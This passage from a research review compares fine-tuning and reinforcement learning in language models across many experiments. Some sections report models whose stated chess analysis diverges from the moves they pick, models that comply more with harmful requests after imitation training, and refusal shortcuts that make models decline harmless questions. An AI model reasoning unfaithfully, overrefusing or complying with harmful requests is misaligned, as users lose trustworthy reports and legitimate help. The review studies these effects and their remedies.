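Always counting a king as 10 is a reward-predictive shortcut because it earns full reward throughout training. Fine-tuning strengthened the shortcut, and reinforcement learning gave the model no incentive to drop it. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a navigation model they had fine-tuned for too long, the model did not recover and kept applying the training rule. Where the starting model could still follow the stated rule, reinforcement learning seems to have preserved that ability.

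The two methods also diverged when only the appearance of the task changed. After training on black suits, the model's success on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with fine-tuning. After training in New York, its success on routes in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with fine-tuning. That test had only 18 routes, so the fall is a single route, from 3 to 2, though the rise from 3 to 14 is still large.

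The reinforcement learner could make up to five attempts at each card problem, with feedback after each one, while the imitator saw only perfect first answers. With one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts. Chu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a model on examples that included mistakes and feedback. Its accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that supervised fine-tuning itself, not its data, was the cause. The test is too narrow to support that conclusion, because the responses all followed one rule and were short forms containing the card numbers and an equation, with no written reasoning.

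### Transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same pattern in more realistic training. They tested over 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred their mathematical gains to other tasks more reliably than those trained by imitation. Because published models differ in many ways, they also trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other was trained using GRPO with a reward for the right answer. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

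| Type of test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

The paper's summary measure, the transferability index, divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics, so it can be misleadingly high when the gain in mathematics is small. A second imitator, trained on short solutions without extended reasoning, gained so little in mathematics that its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning, although it scored lower on three of the four tests.

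The gap in scores is large on the last group of tasks, but some of it may come from the form of the answers. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented facts, imitation lowered the score from 35.7% to 2.3%. A model that had only become worse at recognising them would still be right fairly often by chance.

Huan and colleagues attribute the gap to how far imitation moves the model, which agrees with the KL account of self-generated data. One of their measurements fits this explanation poorly. On the last group of tasks, the model's internal representations shifted almost as much under reinforcement learning (36.9 on their scale) as under imitation (38.2), yet the average score rose under reinforcement learning and fell by more than half under imitation.

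### Did the imitators train for long enough?

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such imitators had been trained too briefly. They used the same base model and teacher, with 20,480 correct mathematics solutions that included long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but the effects elsewhere were mixed or negative, as usual. Over eight passes, scores in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level.

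The next table shows these results beside those of Huan and colleagues, whose shorter runs are in the first three numeric columns. The two groups used different problems and test procedures, so the useful comparison is the change within each experiment.

| Test | Shorter run: before | Shorter run: imitation | Reinforcement learning | Eight passes: before | Eight passes: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
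| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% | 54.7% | 72.8% |

Early in training, the imitators wrote very long responses and kept exploring unproductive paths. Later their responses became shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues think a model first copies the length of the teacher's reasoning and only later learns to use it. Repetition seems to help with the second stage. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate.

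The quality of the solutions also mattered. When short, uneven solutions written by people replaced the teacher's solutions to the same problems, the model's score fell to 38.4% in science and 20.4% in programming. Solutions to Countdown, a toy game that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, worked much better. The game closely resembles the card game of Chu and colleagues. Imitating 20,000 Countdown solutions with long reasoning raised the science score from 44.1% to 53.0% and the AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. By contrast, imitating bare equations in a similar game had damaged performance on the game itself once the rule changed. A model that imitates a written search, with its checks and changes of direction, apparently learns something it can use on other tasks.

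Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same model on the same problems, with the same number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on other abilities were mixed. This shows that imitation can transfer well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the imitation-trained model had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and the GRPO model had none. Ren and colleagues did not match total computation either, and they note that GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

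After imitating long reasoning about mathematics, models also complied with harmful requests more often. In 67.3% of its responses to such requests, the trained model's reasoning justified helping, for example by supposing that the purpose was educational. The figure was 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. The models' reasoning improved, but they became less robust in the third sense, that of keeping old skills and behaviour.

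### Matching the number of responses

In most comparisons, reinforcement learning also uses far more responses. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems from the public DAPO collection, sampling eight responses to each problem at a time. The model's average score on twelve reasoning tests outside mathematics rose from 33.8% to 43.8%.

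They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on responses from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the model they had just trained with GRPO. They used training sets of several sizes.

- With one correct response per problem, each set had about 15,000 examples.
- With as many correct responses as reinforcement learning had produced, each had about 39,600.
- With as many responses as reinforcement learning had used in total, right or wrong, each had about 138,000.

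The smallest and largest sets gave these averages on the twelve tests:

| Number of examples | Qwen3-14B's responses | GRPO-trained model's responses | Best mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 | 34.9% | 38.7% | 40.1% |
| About 138,000 | 36.7% | 43.7% | 44.4% |

Imitation scored nearly as well as reinforcement learning when trained on 39,600 correct responses from the GRPO-trained model, and equally well with the full 138,000. The best large mixture, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning. But that lead is about one standard error and comes from single training runs, and the researchers picked the mixture by its score on these same tests. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6% against 42.5% for reinforcement learning. It is safer to treat both results as ties.

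Increasing the training set from 15,000 to 138,000 examples added 5.0 points when the responses came from the GRPO-trained model, but only 1.8 when they came from Qwen3-14B. The successful imitator therefore depended on reinforcement learning, which had produced the model it copied. As in the digit-recognition task of Shenfeld and colleagues, a model could learn through supervised fine-tuning what another had learned through reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that a trainer could have skipped reinforcement learning.

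Hou and colleagues also tested whether the larger sets helped only because they meant more training. Three passes through the 39,600 correct responses, or several passes through smaller samples of the full set, took about as much computation as training on the larger sets but gave lower scores outside mathematics. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps. The results may differ because a model can fit responses resembling its own in one pass but needs several to fit long reasoning by a much larger teacher.

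Answer format may again explain part of the original gap. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, gives up to ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10%. The model that imitated 15,600 of Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1%, and 0.8% on a variant called MMLU-Pro+. It had presumably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. Without these two tests, reinforcement learning's lead over this model shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.0, and its lead over the model trained on 14,500 responses from the GRPO-trained model shrinks from 5.0 to 1.6.

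### Rare solution methods

Training on more responses per problem also exposes the imitator to more ways of solving it. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each response, such as parity arguments or substitution, and found 138 methods. With one response per problem from the GRPO-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times; with eight, 132 did. When the researchers removed responses that used rare methods, the resulting imitator used those methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 550, and 40 times instead of 108 in correct answers. This suggests that imitators learn rare methods from their data and apply them outside mathematics, but the counts don't show how much of the overall gain these methods explain.

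The paper's theorem describes why imitation could be weak on rare methods. Each type of question has K correct answers, which stand for K methods, and each answer matches a particular cue in the problem. Training problems contain all the cues, so any of the K answers is right, but a test problem contains only one cue, so only the matching answer is right. The model is a one-layer transformer that starts with each cue already mapped to its answer, and training changes only how much it attends to each cue. In the demonstrations, one method is common and the others are rare.

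Supervised fine-tuning raises the attention on a cue according to how often its answer appears in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning gives every correct answer the same reward, so if the model starts with no preferences, it learns to attend to all the cues equally. Both methods then do well on the training problems. On the test problems, for large K:

- reinforcement learning has an error rate of order 1/K³ at most, whichever cue appears;
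- supervised fine-tuning does equally well on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations;
- supervised fine-tuning is right at most half the time on methods that make up 1/K or less.

With 1,000 methods, the two thresholds are about 14.5% and 0.1%, ignoring constants. Since the shares can't add up to more than 100%, at most six methods can pass the higher threshold. The theorem therefore explains how imitation can fail on rare methods better than it explains how more data would fix this. Sampling more responses from the same source makes a rare method more likely to appear at least once, but doesn't change its expected share.

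The reinforcement learning result also depends on the even start and an exact gradient, as did Liang and colleagues' theorem about wording.

### Leaving out problems that are too hard

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that GRPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning because it accidentally filters its training data, ignoring problems whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong. They sampled eight answers to each training question from models that process images, and called a question easy if all eight were right, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then fine-tuned separate models on the easy, medium and hard questions, using the same number of questions for each.

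Hard examples caused the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on hard examples to name objects in photographs raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 on the artistic pictures. When hard examples made up only 5% of the training data, accuracy on the artistic pictures fell by 3.7 points, possibly because hard examples produced the largest updates. Scoring required the exact label, so some hard examples may show objects that the model recognised but called by another word. Training on those labels would then teach it the naming conventions of one dataset.

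Removing the hard questions was enough to close the gap. The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four tests with unfamiliar pictures or descriptions.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation, all questions | 57.6% |
| GRPO, all questions | 59.5% |
| Imitation, medium questions only | 60.4% |
| Imitation, easy and medium questions | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% in the last row, but the four scores average 61.1%.) Easy questions, which GRPO ignores, were also useful, so the filter helps mainly by dropping the hard ones. Similarly, when Hou and colleagues removed the problems that GRPO had never solved, leaving about 10,000 examples, imitation scored higher outside mathematics than it had with 15,000.

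These tests involved labels and positions of objects, not written solutions. Lu and colleagues also tested reasoning, on school questions with images. Ordinary imitation of a large teacher model's solutions scored 53.9% and GRPO scored 53.1%, so GRPO had no lead to explain. Restricting imitation to questions of medium difficulty still raised its score to 55.3%.

Like reinforcement learning, the filter uses the model's own attempts and checks their answers. It uses wrong answers to choose problems, and the model then imitates only right answers. This can protect a model from questions that are too hard for it, but it doesn't remove false steps, such as Betty's doubling, from the chosen solutions.

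### Imitating wrong reasoning

About 98,600 of the 138,000 responses in the largest training sets of Hou and colleagues ended in wrong answers, and training a model to imitate those wrong responses helped. Setlur and colleagues would have expected the opposite, because they thought plain imitation of wrong answers would teach a model errors.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They collected mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned some student models on correct solutions and others on the same number of wrong ones. The table shows the students' average scores on four mathematics tests and on three tests of general reasoning.

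| Student | Mathematics: correct solutions | Mathematics: wrong solutions | General: correct solutions | General: wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

On general reasoning, models trained on wrong solutions scored 12 points higher on average than models trained on correct ones. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions contain many sound steps and are more varied than correct ones, so a model fits them more slowly and is less likely to learn a shortcut. Their method, GLOW, trains on both correct and wrong solutions and gives more weight to those whose loss fell little since the previous pass. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.5% higher on unfamiliar tasks when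 trained with GLOW than when trained to imitate correct solutions alone.

It is unclear, though, how wrong these solutions were. Another model classified the faults and put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions under "evaluation system", which suggests a problem with the scoring or the reference answer. Only 195 had logical errors and 27 had calculation errors. In a second experiment, on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, nearly half of the 8,697 wrong solutions had logical errors, and the benefit of wrong solutions on unfamiliar tasks was smaller, at 1 to 2 points. All four Qwen students in the table also had their largest gap on MMLU-Pro, where answer format may matter. Wrong solutions also tend to come from harder problems, which could account for some of the difference.

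Hou and colleagues also used two language models to grade the intermediate reasoning in their wrong responses. One rated it correct or mostly correct in 91% of the responses examined, and the other in 82%. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong responses with new correct ones, the average score barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.4%.

These results are compatible with the harm Setlur and colleagues saw when they planted bad steps, because they had chosen steps that usually led to failure. An ordinary wrong solution may contain one such step among many useful ones, so imitating it teaches some errors along with much sound reasoning. On tests in other subjects, the benefit of the sound reasoning can outweigh the harm from the errors. Reinforcement learning makes these same responses less likely, so the results suggest that penalties on wrong answers are not necessary for the kind of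 transfer these tests measure. They provide little evidence about whether a model has kept its spurious steps, because none of these benchmarks measures that.

### How the gap changes with model size

Imitation seems to transfer better in larger models. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. The smallest model also kept writing long responses, which larger models did only early in training.

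In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2's training data is public, so they could separate mathematics problems that the models had seen from ones they had not. In the smaller models, reinforcement learning improved reasoning. In the larger ones, its advantage was that the model needed fewer attempts to reach answers that the fine-tuned version could also find. A gap measured on a 7-billion-parameter model, the size that Setlur and colleagues used, may therefore overstate what reinforcement learning adds to a much larger one. The gains from reinforcement learning were weaker in programming, where Ye and colleagues consider the reward a poorer match for the task.

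## What tests with planted spurious features show

To test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, some researchers have planted such features or chosen tasks in which they can check the steps as well as the answer. Their results support the view that advantage weighting has a limit: if a shortcut helps earn the training reward, its advantage is positive, so training strengthens it.

Suppose a model has two ways to start a problem about prices. It can work from the amounts in the problem, which leads to a correct answer 85% of the time on any set of problems, or it can follow a cue, such as "always halve the price", which works on 95% of the training problems but only 50% of the test problems. If the model uses each method half the time, its success rate in training is 0.90, so the cue has an advantage of +0.05 and the sound method has an advantage of −0.05. On the test problems, which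 the model never trains on, the average success rate would be 0.675 and the cue's advantage would be 0.50 − 0.675 = −0.175.

| Training | Use of the cue | Success on training problems | Success on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90.0% | 67.5% |
| Imitating all correct samples, one round | 53% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.1, one round | 73% | 92.3% | 59.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, in the limit | 100% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
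| Imitating a teacher who uses only the sound method | 0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Sharp weights removed Betty's doubling faster than imitation did, but in this example they spread the use of the cue faster. Repeated rejection fine-tuning would also end with a model that uses only the cue. The model that imitates a teacher is the most robust here, because the teacher's solutions show which method to use and the reward doesn't.

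The training data contain evidence against the cue on the 5% of problems where it fails. The cue's advantage is −0.425 on those problems and +0.075 on the other 95%. A model that could tell the two kinds of problem apart would learn to drop the cue where it fails. If the model can't tell them apart, the update averages over both kinds, and the push towards the cue outweighs the push away from it by about 3.4 to 1. With GRPO and large groups, the extra weight on problems that the model nearly always solves raises the ratio to about 6.3 to 1.

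In this example, reinforcement learning favours the sound method instead if that method succeeds more than 95% of the time, or if the trainer adds enough problems on which the cue fails. It favours the shortcut only while the shortcut works better in training than the sound method.

### Planted cues in preference data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which both also use rejected responses. KTO learns from responses labelled good or bad and doesn't need them in pairs. They used each method to train Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each in one version with 10% contaminated examples and another with 90%, for a total of 162 trained models.

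In some datasets, the contaminated correct answers always contained an irrelevant word or date, and the rejected answers never did. In others, the correct answers came from an unusually narrow range. One arithmetic set had only answers from 1 to 5 because the researchers added instructions such as dividing the result by 20. In one set of questions about documents, the preferred response to every contaminated question was "no answer". The table shows average accuracy over the three models at 10% and 90% contamination.

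| Task and planted feature | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, irrelevant word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents, irrelevant word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents, irrelevant date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents, answer late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
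| Documents, "no answer" preferred | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The preference methods did better on arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, where it typically scored 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for the preference methods. The other three datasets tested how well models followed instructions with constraints, and on two of them nearly every model scored close to zero.

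Most of these differences were already present with 10% contamination, so they mainly reflect how well each method taught the task. The change between 10% and 90% is better evidence of the planted feature's effect. An irrelevant word or date had little effect on any method. The "no answer" set had the largest effect, lowering scores by 35.7 points for supervised fine-tuning, 10.7 for KTO and only 2.5 for DPO.

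DPO may have been more stable because it changed the models less. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data, compared with one for DPO, and used a learning rate almost seven times as high. The results don't include the models' scores before training, so they don't show how much each method changed them. The experiment also tests advantage weighting only indirectly, because DPO and KTO learned from a fixed set of whole responses, without fresh samples from the model or an estimate of any step's advantage.

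### A cue that triggers a needless search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the training questions for on-policy reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the mathematics. In one run, every factual question began with the label "Source: WEB_INDEX_742", which has no bearing on whether the model needs to search.

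The researchers then put the same label on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it, a rise of 39.2 percentage points. On a set of harder problems, the label raised the search rate by 19.9 points. Two other cues that suggest looking something up raised search rates by 7.7 to 21.7 points.

In the invented example, the cue earned more reward than the sound method. Here the cue could be reinforced without earning more. During training, "search if the label is there" and "search if the question is factual" applied to the same questions and earned the same reward, so the advantages could not reinforce one rule more than the other. A needless search also has little effect on reward if the final answer is still right. On GSM8K, the model trained with this label scored 83.0% when the label was present and 84.4% when it was absent.

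Cues that suggest programming had almost no such effect. When the mathematics problems in training began with a Python notebook header, adding the same header to factual questions lowered the use of Python by 0.3 points. The largest effect of any programming cue was 5.2 points, close to the 4.1 points for a model trained without cues.

Yang and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to competence. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Competence may matter because it affects the advantage of running code. If running code doesn't raise the chance of success, it has no positive advantage, so training doesn't link the use of Python with the cue.

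The researchers swapped the cues to see whether their meaning also mattered. Code cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model had learned to search well. A cue therefore seems to need a plausible connection to the tool. The evidence that competence matters is weaker, because search was the only tool the model learned to use well and each condition had a single run. A longer run in which the model also mastered Python would be a better test.

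The effect depended on how reliable the cue was in training. One cue asked the model to put its answer between tags. When every training question with this cue was factual, needless searches on the harder mathematics problems rose by 21.7 points. The rise was 11.7 points when 80% of those questions were factual, and close to zero at 70% or below.

### Gains from random rewards

GRPO in its usual form can strengthen even a feature that has no effect on the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. One gave each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of its content. It raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewards for matching a wrong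 answer by 24.1. The spurious rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

When rewards are random, every step has a true advantage of zero. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far repeated updates on one batch can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.85 can rise to 1. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already does often. When the researchers removed it, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy, which rose or fell by chance from run to run.

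The habit that became more common in this model was useful. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. In another model, OLMo2-7B-SFT, 98% of responses contained code, but these were correct only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. A bias towards common habits would be harmful in that model. Such a bias could also entrench an unnecessary step that exact advantages would make neither more nor less common.

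Much of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B required no training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each response with a sentence about solving the problem in Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least beat the results of a good prompt, such as one with worked examples.

Memorization may explain another part of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable gains of this kind to contamination, meaning the test problems were already in the model's earlier training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that its researchers believe the Qwen model had not seen, and concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy.

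Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs that models had memorized answers. They tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, during training on wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the Qwen model's perplexity on the answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. They then restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained Qwen model. On the MATH-500 problems the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench, a test the model had probably not seen, restoring the weights made no difference.

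This is good evidence that the model retrieves some answers, but how many is uncertain. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as memorised if the model solved it only after training, but better reasoning or formatting would produce the same pattern. The selection was also noisy, because the original model scored 78% on these MATH-500 problems in the later test, although it was supposed to have failed them all.

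### Right answers with worse reasoning

If a false statement doesn't affect a model's answer, reinforcement learning does nothing on average to remove it. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in chess, where an engine can check each claim. They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 written analyses. Each analysis compared three candidate moves, estimated the chance of winning after each and chose the best. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding the quality of the chosen move and the format but not the analysis.

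| Model | Training | Found the best move | Chose the move it had rated highest | Average error in estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 21.2% | 96.1% | 0.310 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation, then GRPO | 53.4% | 72.1% | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | 21.5% | 97.8% | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation, then GRPO | 54.1% | 31.2% | 0.732 |

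After GRPO, the Llama-based model found the best move two and a half times as often. Yet in nearly 70% of positions, it did not choose the move with the best chance of winning according to its own analysis. The improvement in its moves evidently did not come from an improvement in its written analysis. Qwen3-8B also considered fewer distinct moves, 1.65 per position instead of 2.20, and often repeated the same one.

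When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on move quality without the written examples, a limit of 2,048 tokens often led to reasoning with long lists of legal moves. A limit of 1,024 tokens led to responses of about 200 tokens with similar accuracy.

A smaller experiment on GSM8K had a similar result. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that agreed with the model's own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. (The paper's abstract also reports that arithmetic within the steps got worse, but the share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%.)

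These flaws emerged during reinforcement learning without anyone planting them. The models had already learned consistent reasoning by imitation, and more precise step advantages would not have prevented the flaws.

### A sound strategy that gives way on harder problems

A model can also learn a sound method and then abandon it on unfamiliar problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and one output, and asked for two different inputs that produce that output. The model could work backward through the code, which they call derivation, or guess whole inputs and test them, which they call enumeration. They trained the model with a variant of GRPO on 18 functions and tested it on others.

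On new functions of the same difficulty, the trained model used derivation 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. When it had to find more inputs per problem, accuracy stayed above 80%. On three harder sets, with longer outputs or functions that change the length of the text, it used derivation less than half the time. It was 6% accurate on the length-changing functions. In most failures, the model kept listing possible inputs until it ran out of space.

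A shortcut that predicts reward cannot explain this failure, because the model had earned most of its training reward with the right method. Pang and Wang argue that rewarding correct answers favours derivation because each step rules out many wrong inputs at once and so raises the chance of success. Their argument covers only the problems in the training set, so it doesn't establish which method the model will use when a problem looks different. A simple classifier could partly predict the model's strategy from its internal state before the model had written any reasoning, which suggests that the model often chose a method without first analysing the function.

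### The same flaw under both methods

None of these experiments compares imitation and on-policy reinforcement learning on the same planted feature. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, came close to this comparison by applying the two methods in sequence. They planted errors in GSM8K solutions, including wrong operations, random numbers and needless steps. Some altered solutions ended in a wrong answer, while others reached the right answer after wrong reasoning, as Betty's does. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 360 corrupted versions of the data and one clean version.

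As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average accuracy with two attempts per problem fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. GRPO on the original problems then raised the models' accuracy to about 60%. Even the worst of them ended within 2 points of the model that had started from clean solutions. This extends Setlur and colleagues' repair, which used pairs, to on-policy training and a wider range of errors.

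The result applies to errors that lower reward. GRPO used the correct reference answers, so most of the planted errors would have had negative advantages. Misra and colleagues measured only final answers, so errors may have survived in the steps of correct solutions, as they did in chess. The researchers also didn't test a second round of imitation on clean solutions, which might also have repaired the corrupted models.

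Another result suggests that the first stage, fine-tuning, mattered mainly for format. Accuracy after GRPO was 69.3% when the model was first fine-tuned on eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. It was 60.7% after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning.

Under both methods, models can learn shortcuts that do earn reward even when nobody planted them. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The models became less safe when the researchers removed only the standard formatting around the user's message. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to rely on this formatting within about 40 steps. Over the next 60 steps, it increasingly refused harmless questions because they contained words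 such as "exploit". By then nearly every response earned the full reward, so little signal remained to correct the habit, much as in the star-graph experiment once the model had memorised its training graphs.

The card game that Chu and colleagues used comes closest to a parallel test, because the same shortcut worked throughout training under both methods. But the shortcut had no advantage over following the rule stated in the prompt, which worked just as well.

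No one appears to have run a decisive test, which would need a cue that earns more reward in training than the model's sound method does. Such a test could compare three models trained on the same problems: one that imitates a teacher, one that repeatedly imitates its own correct samples, and one trained with GRPO. Going by the invented example, the second and third models would both learn to follow the cue. The first would avoid it only if the teacher's solutions clearly showed the sound method.

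### Remedies

The remedies in these experiments change the reward, the training problems or the trained model, and none requires more accurate advantage estimates. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The effect of the "WEB_INDEX" label on GSM8K searches fell from 39.2 points to zero, and accuracy did not fall.

It is unclear how this penalty worked. The label never appeared on a mathematics problem in training, so the penalty could not act directly on the combination that caused the trouble. The penalty may have made the model search less in general. The reported tests of the remedy are all in mathematics, where a model that never searched would do equally well.

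Kim and colleagues rewarded each claim in the chess analysis that a program could verify, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often. The Llama-based model then chose its own highest-rated move in 98.5% of positions and found the best move 54.5% of the time. On GSM8K, the share of correct calculations rose to 90.5% with no loss of accuracy. The rewards and the tests covered largely the same claims, so some improvement was expected. Three language models that judged the chess explanations more broadly also preferred them to explanations from GRPO alone at similar accuracy. The method requires a task where a program can check the intermediate claims.

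A trainer who knows about a bad habit can withhold reward from responses that show it. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding only the format of an answer lowered OLMo2-7B-SFT's accuracy. When they also required the response to contain no Python, accuracy rose by 8.9 points.

Changing the training problems can lead a model to use derivation more often, even when the new problems are less like the test. Pang and Wang replaced half of their training problems with ones that have a single correct input. A guess is less likely to succeed on these, so derivation has a larger advantage over enumeration. The model then used derivation nearly twice as often on the harder sets and was much more accurate there. When three-quarters of the problems had a single correct input, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate, apparently because it had less practice at finding several inputs.

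Liu and colleagues added harmless questions that contained the same sensitive words as the harmful ones, so refusing whenever one of those words appeared no longer always earned reward. They also trained the model to give the same response when it could not attend to the formatting. Together, these changes cut needless refusals by more than 58% and reduced the loss of safety from removing the formatting by up to 72%. Adding problems on which the cue fails has a similar effect in the invented example, where the cue's advantage becomes negative once it works on fewer than 85% of problems.

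When retraining is impractical, a trainer can still check how much a model's gains depend on a shortcut. Yan and colleagues built a detector for the internal signal they associate with memorised answers, and weakened the relevant part of the network whenever the detector responded. The detector responded to 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had solved only after training, and the model then failed 19 of those 79. On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, the detector never responded and the scores stayed the same.
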